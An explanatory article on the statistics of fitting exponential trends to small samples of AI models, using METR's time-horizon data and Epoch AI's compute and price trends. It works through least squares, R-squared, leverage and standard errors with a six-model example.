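# Fitting exponential trends to small samples of AI models: goodness of fit, standard errors and forecasts

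## What a log-linear trend is and how it is fitted to data on AI models

A log-linear trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of a quantity plotted against time. A quantity that follows such a line grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Researchers fit the same kind of line to the computing power used to train AI models, the price of using them, and the length of the tasks they can complete. A reported doubling time for an AI capability, such as seven months, is usually calculated from the slope of such a line.

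Researchers usually fit the line by ordinary least squares, a simple and long-established method. The difficulty is that they often have data on only a dozen AI models, sometimes fewer, which may be too few for what people use the slope for.

### From a constant factor to a straight line

Suppose that an AI model can complete tasks of 4 minutes, and that this length doubles every five months: 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. On a chart in minutes the curve hugs the floor and then shoots up. The base-2 logarithms of the same numbers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, a staircase with equal steps. More generally, if a quantity h starts at h₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years

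h = h₀ · gᵗ, and therefore log h = log h₀ + t · log g.

The second equation is a straight line in t that starts at log h₀ and has slope log g. On a logarithmic scale, only growth by a constant factor gives a straight line. Growth by a constant amount, such as ten minutes every month, gives a curve that gets less steep over time, and growth at a rising percentage rate gives one that gets steeper.

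The base of the logarithm is a matter of taste. Base 2 is convenient because the slope then counts doublings. Published work states the same slope in several other units, though, and a reader who wants to compare two results has to convert. With b for the slope in doublings per day:

- doubling time in days: T = 1/b
- factor of growth per year: g = 2^(365·b) = 2^(365/T)
- orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year: 0.301 × 365 × b, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2

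*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives one slope in three of these forms. The cost of training the most compute-intensive AI models grew 2.4-fold a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or one doubling every 9 months. (The rounded factor of 2.4 gives a doubling time closer to 9.5 months.) The interval of 2.0 to 2.9 for the yearly factor becomes 12 down to 8 months for the doubling time, with the order reversed because faster growth means a shorter doubling time.

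Rounding can cause larger discrepancies than that. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), an early and much-cited set of such fits, lists a slope of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 6.7 months for the same line, fitted to 79 AI models. Calculating the doubling time from the rounded slope of 0.5 gives 7.2 months instead.

Logarithms also turn products into sums. Training compute is hardware speed times the number of chips times training time, so the slopes of the three log-linear trends should add up to the slope for training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI models, fitted a trend to each of the three. Hardware speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. In doublings per year, that is 0.50 + 0.76 + 0.61 = 1.87, or a factor of 3.6 a year, while the direct fit to training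 compute gave a factor of 4.17. The sum is lower because different models are missing data for different variables, so the fits do not all use the same models.

When a trend line is extended, an error in its slope can change the forecast much more than an error in its height. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a calculation that shows the difference. In this paper METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The calculation starts from OpenAI's o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes, and uses a doubling time of 218 days, or 3.2-fold growth a year. Reaching a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If the true doubling time were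 twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. If instead every measured horizon were too high by a factor of two, it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years.

### Which quantities, and why the samples are small

Training compute has the longest record. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that it grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, both for notable AI models in general and for frontier models, defined here as those among the ten largest by training compute when released. In a later summary, Epoch AI estimated a factor of roughly 5 a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

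The same method works for prices, except that the slope is negative and the doubling time becomes a halving time. Epoch AI picked a level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, listed successively cheaper AI models that reached it, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. For that level, the price fell 40-fold a year. Across levels and tests, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which combines Epoch AI's test scores with archived price lists, also fits an exponential fall in price for a given level of performance.

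In common units the examples look like this:

| Quantity | Source | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI | 4 to 5 | 2.0 to 2.3 | doubles in 5 to 6 months |
| Training cost | *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* | 2.4 | 1.3 | doubles in about 9 months |
| Price of GPT-4's score on science questions | Epoch AI | 1/40 | −5.3 | halves in 2.3 months |
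| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 3.4 | 1.8 | doubles in 207 days |

The trends in these rows are fitted to modest numbers of data points. The fit for training cost uses 41 AI models. The fit for the 40-fold yearly fall in price uses six, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Microsoft's Phi 4 in December 2024. Over that period, the fitted price drops from $53 to 8 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other price trends are each fitted to four to nine points. For the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues used 12 frontier models from a six-year period, seven of them from 2024 and 2025.

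Samples are small partly because there are few frontier AI models. Only a handful of companies can afford to train one, and each releases a few a year. Not all of these are measured. METR explains on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that its capacity is limited. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the AI models without a time horizon. Developers also withdraw old AI models. This is partly why METR (2026), after enlarging its set of tasks, re-measured only 14 of the 33 AI models that had an estimate on the old set. Eleven of the 14 had been state of the art at release.

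METR's evaluation of one AI model involves about a thousand separate runs, but it produces only one point on the chart. More runs make that point more precise without adding to the number of models in the sample. Researchers also cannot draw a different sample of models from 2023, because the industry's releases that year are already fixed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Compute and prices could in principle be looked up, but a time horizon has to be estimated statistically. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress this point in their independent reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and contrast the plotted time horizons with the transistor counts behind Moore's law.

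METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of them with several years of experience, and times them as they carry out tasks. Typically about four people attempt each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the times and then undoing the logarithm. Two successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts the success of AI models better. They add that dropping the failed attempts biases the lengths downwards, most of all for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded.

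By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set have no usable human times, so an expert's estimate is used instead. The share is far higher among tasks of eight hours or longer, where METR had human times for 5 of 31.

Each AI model then attempts each task, about six times in the current procedure, and every run counts as a success or a failure. A run succeeds if its score reaches a threshold that METR sets with human performance in mind. The result is a cloud of successes and failures over task length, with successes crowding at the short end. Through it METR draws a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

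log(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log h − log t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, the odds are one to one, and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The number β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

Another result in the paper indicates a typical value of β. The task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. An AI model with a 60-minute horizon would therefore succeed on about 80% of attempts at 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, about 20% of attempts at five-hour tasks.

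An AI model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, including tasks at its 50% time horizon. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs on the same task therefore provide less information than the same number of independent runs would. In the data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, all runs by the same AI model on the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent in the way the simple logistic fit assumes. METR also accounts for similarity between tasks by grouping similar tasks into families and giving each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n.

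METR estimates each model's time horizon from its successes and failures and from how long the tasks take people. It uses the release date only to plot the model on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian rightly count this in METR's favour, because it means the procedure does not build exponential growth into the chart. But they question the vertical scale. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is a smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both cover the same distance on the chart.

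### Ordinary least squares

With the dots in place, the line itself is the easy part. Write x for the release date of an AI model, in days from some starting point, and y for the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon h. The equation is

log₂ h = a + b · date + error, or in short y = a + b·x + e.

Here a is the height of the line at day zero, b is its slope in doublings per day, and e is this AI model's vertical deviation from the line. Kwa and colleagues fit an equation of this form.

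For any trial values of a and b, every AI model has a residual, y − a − b·x, its vertical distance from the line. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible:

S = Σ (y − a − b·x)²

where Σ means adding up over all the AI models. At the minimum, a small change in a or in b no longer lowers S, so both derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to a gives Σ (y − a − b·x) = 0. The residuals cancel out, and the line passes through the point of averages (x̄, ȳ):

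a = ȳ − b·x̄

The derivative with respect to b gives Σ x·(y − a − b·x) = 0. Putting in the value of a and rearranging yields

b = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)²

The numerator is large when later AI models have longer horizons, and the denominator measures how widely the dates are spread. The numerator is in doublings times days and the denominator is in days squared, so the slope is in doublings per day.

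Because the fit uses logarithms, it measures errors as ratios. A horizon twice the line's value and one half the line's value count as equally far off, whether the line is at 3 minutes or 300. The fit also measures distance vertically, so it treats the dates as exact and attributes all the error to the horizons.

So far this is arithmetic. The formulas return a line for any set of points whose dates are not all the same, including points on a circle. Assumptions enter when somebody takes the slope to stand for something beyond the points, and the standard ones concern the errors:

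- **Linear mean.** At every date the errors average zero, so that the expected value of log₂ h really does lie on a straight line.
- **Equal spread.** The errors scatter equally widely early and late.
- **Independence.** The error of one AI model carries no information about the error of another.

If all three assumptions hold, the least-squares slope is right on average (unbiased), and it varies less from sample to sample than any other unbiased estimate that is a weighted sum of the y values (the Gauss–Markov theorem). Exact intervals for small samples usually also require normally distributed errors.

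Taking logarithms helps data on AI models meet the condition of equal spread. METR's confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 from 170 to 729 minutes. The second interval is about a hundred times as wide in minutes, but the top of each is about 4.3 times the bottom, so they are almost equally wide on a log scale. Kwa and colleagues also tried weighted least squares, which gives some points more weight than others, and found that it made little difference.

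The assumption that errors are independent is less secure. All the AI models face the same tasks, so if METR happened to pick tasks that AI models find easy for their length, every horizon would be too long. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, but they trust the trend more than any single horizon because an error common to all the data points moves the line up or down without changing its slope. That reasoning holds for errors that all AI models share equally, but not for errors shared only by neighbouring models, as when one company uses similar training methods for two AI models released a few months apart. Two such models provide less information about the trend than two with independent errors.

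A linear mean is the hardest condition to check with few points, because ordinary scatter can hide a gentle bend.

### Six AI models by hand

The table below shows six rows from the results METR published in January 2026. The dates are when OpenAI and Anthropic released the AI models, and x is the number of days since the release of GPT-4.

| AI model | Release date | x (days) | Time horizon h (minutes) | METR's interval | y = log₂ h |
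|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 713 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.907 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 764 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.919 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 58–170 | 6.658 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 877 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.741 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 986 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.322 |

This teaching sample is small enough to work through with a pocket calculator. METR's own fits use more AI models and give doubling times of 89 to 196 days, depending on the starting year. METR ran GPT-4 on the new tasks with its older testing software, before the model went out of service. According to METR's tracker, on 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the regularisation (a setting that limits extreme fits) of its logistic curves, so the January values are not its latest.

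The average of x is 690 days and the average of y is 6.226. Subtracting them gives the ingredients of the slope:

| AI model | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product | (x − x̄)² | Horizon on the fitted line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −690 | −4.418 | 3,049 | 476,100 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | −0.319 | −7 | 529 | 83 |
| o3 | 74 | 0.693 | 51 | 5,476 | 105 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 110 | 0.432 | 48 | 12,100 | 123 |
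| GPT-5 | 187 | 1.516 | 283 | 34,969 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 296 | 2.096 | 620 | 87,616 | 287 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 4,044 | 616,790 | |

The slope is b = 4,044 / 616,790 = 0.00656 doublings per day. Its inverse is the doubling time, about 153 days, or five months. A year contains 2.4 doublings, which is growth by a factor of 5.3, or 0.72 orders of magnitude. The line's height at day zero is a = 6.226 − 0.00656 × 690 = 1.70, which corresponds to 3.3 minutes.

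The first and last rows alone give a rough check on the doubling time. An increase from 3.5 to 320 minutes is a factor of 91, or 6.5 doublings, and 986 days divided by 6.5 is about 151 days. Minimising horizontal instead of vertical distances would give 150 days, so the choice of method hardly matters for these data.

The points lie close to the line, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for) of 0.98. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is furthest from the line, since METR measured 60 minutes, 28% less than the line's value of 83 minutes on its release date. GPT-5 is 22% above the line and Claude Opus 4.5 is 11% above it. A greater concern is that GPT-4 alone contributes 3,049 of the 4,044 total in the column of products, or three quarters, because it was released almost two years before the next AI model in the sample.

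### Three uses of the same line

The line can serve as a description of the data. Between March 2023 and November 2025, the measured horizons of these six AI models doubled roughly every 153 days. Because this describes only those six measurements, it doesn't depend on the assumptions about errors, and it will remain true whatever happens in 2027.

The fitted line can also serve as an estimate of a growth rate. The six AI models are then a sample used to estimate something more general, perhaps how fast the time horizon of the frontier was growing in those years, which other releases and another set of tasks would also have shown. Under this reading, the doubling time of 153 days has a margin of error (the standard error of the slope is about 7% of its value), which is reliable only to the extent that the assumptions of equal spread and independence hold. The estimate also depends on how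 the models were selected, which was not at random. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable AI models, and it tends to prioritize measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. The six models here are a further selection from that list.

Forecasting is the most demanding use. On 24 November 2026, a year after the last point in the sample, the line stands at about 25 hours. To read this as a prediction is to assume that whatever produced the growth up to 2025 carried on at the same pace afterwards, and no formula in this section bears on whether it did. (METR's present tasks could not settle the matter either, since it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.)

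Researchers often use one growth rate for all three purposes. Epoch AI uses growth of 4 to 5 times a year both to summarize training compute up to 2024 and as a "baseline for expectations of growth in the future", before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Kwa and colleagues also extend their fitted line to forecast when AI models will be able to complete month-long tasks. They varied the tasks, runs, AI models and fit settings to see how much the forecast date changed. They write that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which this exercise doesn't cover.

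## What R-squared shows and what it does not

R-squared, the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, follows from the residuals. With ŷ for the height of the line on an AI model's release date and ȳ again for the average of y, the formula is

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

The numerator is the sum of squared residuals, which least squares minimizes. The denominator is the same sum for a flat line at the average. R-squared therefore compares the fitted line with a line that ignores the dates. It is 0 if the dates don't improve the fit and 1 if every point lies exactly on the fitted line.

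For the six AI models of the worked example the ingredients are as follows. The last column is needed a little further on.

| AI model | Residual (doublings) | Squared residual | (y − ȳ)² | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 19.52 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.47 | 0.221 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| o3 | 0.21 | 0.043 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.29 | 0.083 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.084 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
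| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 4.39 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.466 | 26.98 | 2 |

So R² = 1 − 0.466/26.98 = 0.98.

Small samples flatter this number. Any two points give an R-squared of 1, and a polynomial with six coefficients would run exactly through all six AI models. Statisticians therefore often report an adjusted R-squared, which includes a penalty for each coefficient:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

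Here n is the number of points and k is the number of coefficients apart from the intercept. With n = 6 and k = 1, the adjusted value still rounds to 0.98. The correction is small because a straight line has only one slope, and it does not address the problems in the rest of this section.

### How much depends on GPT-4

Two fits with high R-squared values can give forecasts that differ by a factor of two. When GPT-4 is removed from the sample and the line is refitted, R-squared falls from 0.98 to 0.92 (0.89 adjusted), which still looks very good. But the doubling time falls from 153 days to 118, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 5.3 to a factor of 8.6, and the forecast for 24 November 2026 rises from 25 hours to 50.

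Leverage measures how strongly a single point can pull the line because of its position on the time axis. For a point with date x it is

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

and for a straight line the leverages always add up to 2. With six evenly influential points each would have a leverage of one third. GPT-4 has 1/6 + 476,100/616,790 = 0.94, because of its early release date. If METR had measured GPT-4's horizon one doubling higher, the line at that date would have moved up by 0.94 of a doubling. The line has to pass close to GPT-4, wherever GPT-4 happens to be.

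This is also why GPT-4 has the smallest residual in the table. It is only 8% above a line that its own data point largely determines. A line fitted to the other five AI models and extended back to March 2023 gives 1.1 minutes, while METR measured 3.5 minutes for GPT-4.

Setting GPT-4 to the bottom of METR's interval for it (1.6 minutes) and leaving the other five models unchanged gives a doubling time of 128 days and an R-squared of 0.99. Setting it to the top (6.9 minutes) gives 183 days and 0.96. A measurement error in one AI model can thus change the estimated growth rate substantially while the fit remains excellent.

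### A wide range makes for a high value

R-squared fell to 0.92 because the five remaining horizons are more alike. These points lie slightly closer to their line than the six did to theirs, with a typical residual (the square root of the mean squared residual) of 0.24 doublings, compared with 0.28 when GPT-4 was included. But the denominator in R-squared, the sum of (y − ȳ)², fell from 27.0 to 3.6, since GPT-4 alone contributed 19.5 of the 27.0.

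R-squared rises with the length of the period sampled, even if AI models scatter just as widely around the trend. Suppose that a time horizon doubles every 150 days and that models scatter around the line by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. If a researcher spreads a sample evenly over one year, R-squared will be about 0.7. Over six years, it will be about 0.99. In either case, the next model will typically miss the line by a factor of about 1.4. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the slope, but only if the growth rate was the same throughout.

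METR deliberately widened the range of horizons it measured. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues tested nine AI models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks of a minute or longer. The error bars were very wide, and using only the 2024 models changed the doubling time from about six months to about three. They then wrote 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds so that they could include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The horizons now run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300. Widening the range was a sensible way to stabilize the slope, but it would also have produced a high R-squared almost regardless of how closely the recent models follow the trend line.

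An effect can be real even when R-squared is low. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and found that each extra point lowers success rates by about 8 percentage points. The R-squared of that relationship is only 0.25, because many other things make a task hard. R-squared is also unaffected by an error that all the points share, since such an error only moves the whole line up or down.

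### Why series that grow over time fit each other so well

Statisticians have known for a century that quantities that change steadily over time produce impressive fits. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, recounts an example that the British statistician Udny Yule presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 1925. Yule plotted the share of marriages in England that took place in the Church of England against the death rate for 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. For a straight line, R-squared is the square of the correlation, here 0.90, yet nobody thinks the decline in Church of England marriages lowered the death rate.

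Yule then looked for the assumption that had failed. The usual test for a correlation assumes that the observations are independent. Yule used playing cards to generate random numbers, and two unrelated series of independent numbers had correlations close to zero, as they should. He also took running totals of the numbers, which produced random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Two unrelated random walks often had large correlations, positive or negative.

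Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, repeated the experiment by computer and gave the phenomenon its usual name. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. The standard test gave a significant result at the 5% level in about three quarters of cases. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, it did so in 96% of cases, and the average adjusted R-squared was 0.59. The econometrician Peter Phillips later proved that R-squared in such regressions does not shrink towards zero as the series get longer (Ventosa-Santaulària 2009, *Spurious Regression*). He also proved that the test statistic for the slope keeps growing, so the test is certain to give a false positive in a long enough sample.

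Those are regressions of one series on another, whereas a trend line for AI models is a regression on time. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) fitted straight lines in time to random walks with no tendency to rise or fall. R-squared was around 0.44 whatever the length of the series, and the conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) worked out the theory behind such fits, which earlier researchers had mostly studied by simulation.

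A value of 0.44 is far below 0.98, but a random walk with drift is the more relevant comparison, because nobody thinks that AI time horizons wander without direction. In each period, such a series moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. Johansen proves that the correlation between two series with drift tends to plus or minus one as they get longer, even if their shocks are unrelated. The same reasoning applies when one of the two series is the calendar date.

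A rough calculation gives an idea of the speed. Let the average step be μ, the standard deviation of the shocks σ, and the number of points n. The drift spreads the points out along the vertical axis, with a variance of about μ²n²/12. The accumulated shocks leave the points scattered around the fitted line with a variance of about σ²n/15. For a long series the first term swamps the second, and dividing one by the other gives

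R² ≈ 1 − 0.8 · (σ/μ)² / n

Even when progress is very uneven, with shocks as large as the average step, R-squared is about 0.93 for 12 points and 0.99 for 100.

We would expect a high R-squared if the logarithm of the time horizon returns to a fixed line after every deviation, but also if each new AI model builds on the last one and deviations are permanent, as in a random walk with drift. The difference hardly matters for describing the past. Phillips has argued, in work that Ventosa-Santaulària summarises, that a trend line fitted to a random walk is a legitimate representation of the observed period. But the difference matters a good deal for forecasts, because the error in a random walk with drift accumulates from step to step.

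Granger and Newbold recommended fitting the changes as well as the levels and comparing the results. They cited an example they admitted was extreme, D. K. Sheppard's regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock, which used sixteen yearly observations from 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R-squared was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes. Adjusted R-squared can be negative because it includes a penalty for extra coefficients, which can exceed the improvement in fit they provide. The textbook chapter *Regression with Stationary Time Series* gives another example, in which regressing attendance at American League baseball games on GDP per head produces an R-squared of 0.94 in levels and 0.005 in yearly changes.

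Growth between consecutive releases of the six AI models was much less regular than a doubling time of 153 days with an R-squared of 0.98 suggests. The measured horizon doubled every 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every 50 days from there to o3, then fell from o3 to Claude Opus 4. It then doubled every 71 days up to GPT-5 and every 188 days up to Claude Opus 4.5. Some of this unevenness must be measurement error, which has a large effect on the estimated rate when two releases are only 36 days apart.

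Granger and Newbold also warned about low values of the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is the sum of the squared differences between consecutive residuals divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they drift slowly from one side of the line to the other. Granger and Newbold regarded a high R-squared with a low Durbin–Watson statistic as proof that an equation is wrong, and mention a published equation with an R-squared of 0.99 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.09. For the six AI models the statistic is about 3, so the residuals show no sign of drifting, although six residuals are only weak evidence.

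### Shapes that the number conceals

Data sets with very different shapes can have the same R-squared. The best-known examples are four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973 in *Graphs in Statistical Analysis*. Each has eleven points, and all four have the same averages, fitted line and R-squared of 0.67. The first is an ordinary cloud around a line, and the second is a smooth arc. In the third, ten points lie on a perfect line and the eleventh is far off it, which tilts the fit. In the fourth, ten points share a single x value and the eleventh is far to the right, so the slope depends entirely on that one point. The GPT-4 sample is close to the fourth case, with a leverage of 0.94 instead of 1.

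For AI trends the arc is probably the greater worry, because a bend in a log-linear trend is a change in the growth rate. If a quantity doubles every eight months for four years and then every four months for two more years, and is measured monthly with no scatter, a single straight line fitted to its logarithm has an R-squared of 0.97. The fitted doubling time is 6.4 months, which is wrong for both periods, and the line falls further behind the quantity with every month of extrapolation. A plot of the residuals would clearly show the bend, since they are positive at both ends and negative in between.

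The exponential fit to METR's data has an excellent R-squared, but the growth rate may not be constant. Kwa and colleagues report that o3, the most recent AI model in their sample, lies significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006), and they suggest that growth may have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

### Logarithms and minutes

R-squared also depends on the scale, because taking logarithms changes both the errors and the total variation. Tarald Kvålseth's *Cautionary Note about R²* (1985) is the usual reference for the warning that values from the two scales can't be compared. For the six AI models, converting the fitted line back into minutes and computing the residuals in minutes lowers R-squared from 0.98 to 0.94, although the curve and the data are the same.

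The two scales also give different weight to different AI models. A miss of 20% is 0.8 minutes for a horizon of 4 minutes and 40 minutes for a horizon of 200 minutes. After squaring, the second miss counts 2,500 times as much as the first if measured in minutes, but the same if measured in logarithms. A comparison in minutes therefore mostly reflects how well the curve fits the latest AI models, and whether that is desirable depends on what the curve is for.

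*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) compares several curves for METR's data by their mean squared error on the raw scale. METR's exponential curve has an error of 340, and an S-shaped curve that flattens out has an error of 27. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its curve to minimise the error in logarithms. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that their own more elaborate curves have more parameters. Their results therefore do not show which curve fits better on equal terms.

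### METR's argument from a high R-squared

Kwa and colleagues use R-squared to defend their choice of an exponential curve. Its R-squared is at least 0.96, with the exact value depending on the data and method, while the linear and hyperbolic curves they tried fit poorly. (A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date.) Since they have only 12 frontier models and the exponential already fits so well with two parameters, they expect curves with more parameters to overfit, that is, to fit noise in the sample and predict worse.

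This is convincing evidence against linear growth, and the teaching sample reproduces it. For the six AI models, a straight line in minutes has an R-squared of 0.59, against 0.94 for the exponential curve on the same scale. But this gap depends entirely on the early AI models. For the five from 2025 alone, a line that rises by about one minute a day has an R-squared of 0.96 in minutes, compared with 0.94 for the exponential curve, and the two tie at 0.92 in logarithms. The straight line is ruled out because it gives a time horizon of minus ten and a half hours when extended back to GPT-4's release date.

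METR's full sample also depends on early AI models, though less strongly. With the release dates that Ge and colleagues list, GPT-2 has a leverage of 0.53 among the 12 frontier models and GPT-3 has 0.31, so two AI models from 2019 and 2020 account for over 40% of the total leverage. GPT-2's position on the chart depends on the very short tasks, because METR could not run it on the longer ones and scored it zero on them. Kwa and colleagues found that leaving out those zeros makes a negligible difference.

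Ge and colleagues object that METR compared its exponential with too few alternatives. They cite an R-squared of 0.98 and argue that it is hard to interpret when the only alternatives whose results are shown are a straight line and a hyperbola, neither of which levels off. They call exponential growth plausible and don't claim to have refuted it, but they think data alone are not enough to decide between it and a plateau.

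The two sides are closer on this last point than the titles of their papers suggest. Kwa and colleagues write that the early part of a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Curves that look the same over the observed dates will have nearly the same R-squared, so a higher value for the exponential could not have ruled out such a logistic curve. METR's preference for two parameters is sensible for a sample of 12. It gives a reason not to trust an elaborate curve, but it doesn't show that AI progress follows the simple one.

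## Standard errors and confidence intervals for a slope from few points

The slope for the six AI models would have been different if METR had used other tasks, or if OpenAI and Anthropic had released other AI models. The standard error estimates how much the slope would vary across such alternative samples, and it can be derived in a few lines from the least-squares formula.

Suppose that log₂ h really does follow a straight line with slope β, plus an error e for each AI model. Substituting this into the formula for the fitted slope gives

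b = β + Σ (x − x̄)·e / Σ (x − x̄)²

The fitted slope is therefore the true slope plus a weighted sum of the errors, with the largest weights on the AI models furthest from the average release date. If the errors are independent and all have the same standard deviation σ, their variances add up, and the result simplifies to

Var(b) = σ² / Σ (x − x̄)²

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the estimated slope. Quadrupling the number of AI models over the same period halves the standard error, as does doubling the length of the period with the same number of models.

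Nobody knows σ, so researchers estimate it from the residuals:

s² = Σ (y − ŷ)² / (n − 2)

The divisor is n − 2 because the line's intercept and slope are both estimated from the data. Least squares makes the residuals sum to zero and be uncorrelated with the dates, so any four of the six residuals determine the other two. With only two AI models, the line passes through both points, so both residuals are zero and the scatter can't be estimated.

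For the six AI models, the squared residuals add up to 0.466, so the residual standard deviation is s = √(0.466/4) = 0.341 doublings, and a typical model lies off the line by a factor of about 1.27. The standard error of the slope is s divided by the square root of the sum of squared date differences, √616,790 = 785 days. This gives 0.00043 doublings per day, or 6.6% of the slope.

### The t multiplier

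In a large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In a small sample, the interval has to be wider because s is a rough estimate and can easily be too low. If the errors are normally distributed, the difference between b and β, divided by the standard error, follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. The multiplier that replaces 1.96 is 2.23 for 12 points, 2.78 for six, 3.18 for five and 12.71 for three. Using 1.96 with six points would give an interval that covers the true slope about 88% of the time.

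The table applies this to the teaching sample and to two subsets of it.

| | All six AI models | Without GPT-4 | Last three only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Slope (doublings per day) | 0.00656 | 0.00848 | 0.00870 |
| Residual spread s (doublings) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| √Σ (x − x̄)² (days) | 785 | 213 | 132 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.00043 | 0.00144 | 0.00243 |
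| t multiplier | 2.78 | 3.18 | 12.71 |
| 95% interval for the slope | 0.0054 to 0.0078 | 0.0039 to 0.0131 | −0.0221 to 0.0395 |
| Doubling time (days) | 153 (129 to 187) | 118 (76 to 257) | 115 (no upper limit) |

Removing GPT-4 more than triples the standard error because the release dates of the remaining five AI models span nine months instead of 32. The error grows even though these five models scatter slightly less around their line. But if growth sped up somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the narrower interval with GPT-4 included, 129 to 187 days, is a fairly precise estimate of an average of two different rates.

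An exponential trend fitted to the last three AI models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) has a respectable R-squared of 0.93, but the confidence interval for its slope runs from a horizon that halves every 45 days to one that doubles every 25 days.

For a published fit that comes with R-squared but no standard error, a reader can work out the latter:

standard error / slope = √( (1 − R²) / (R² · (n − 2)) )

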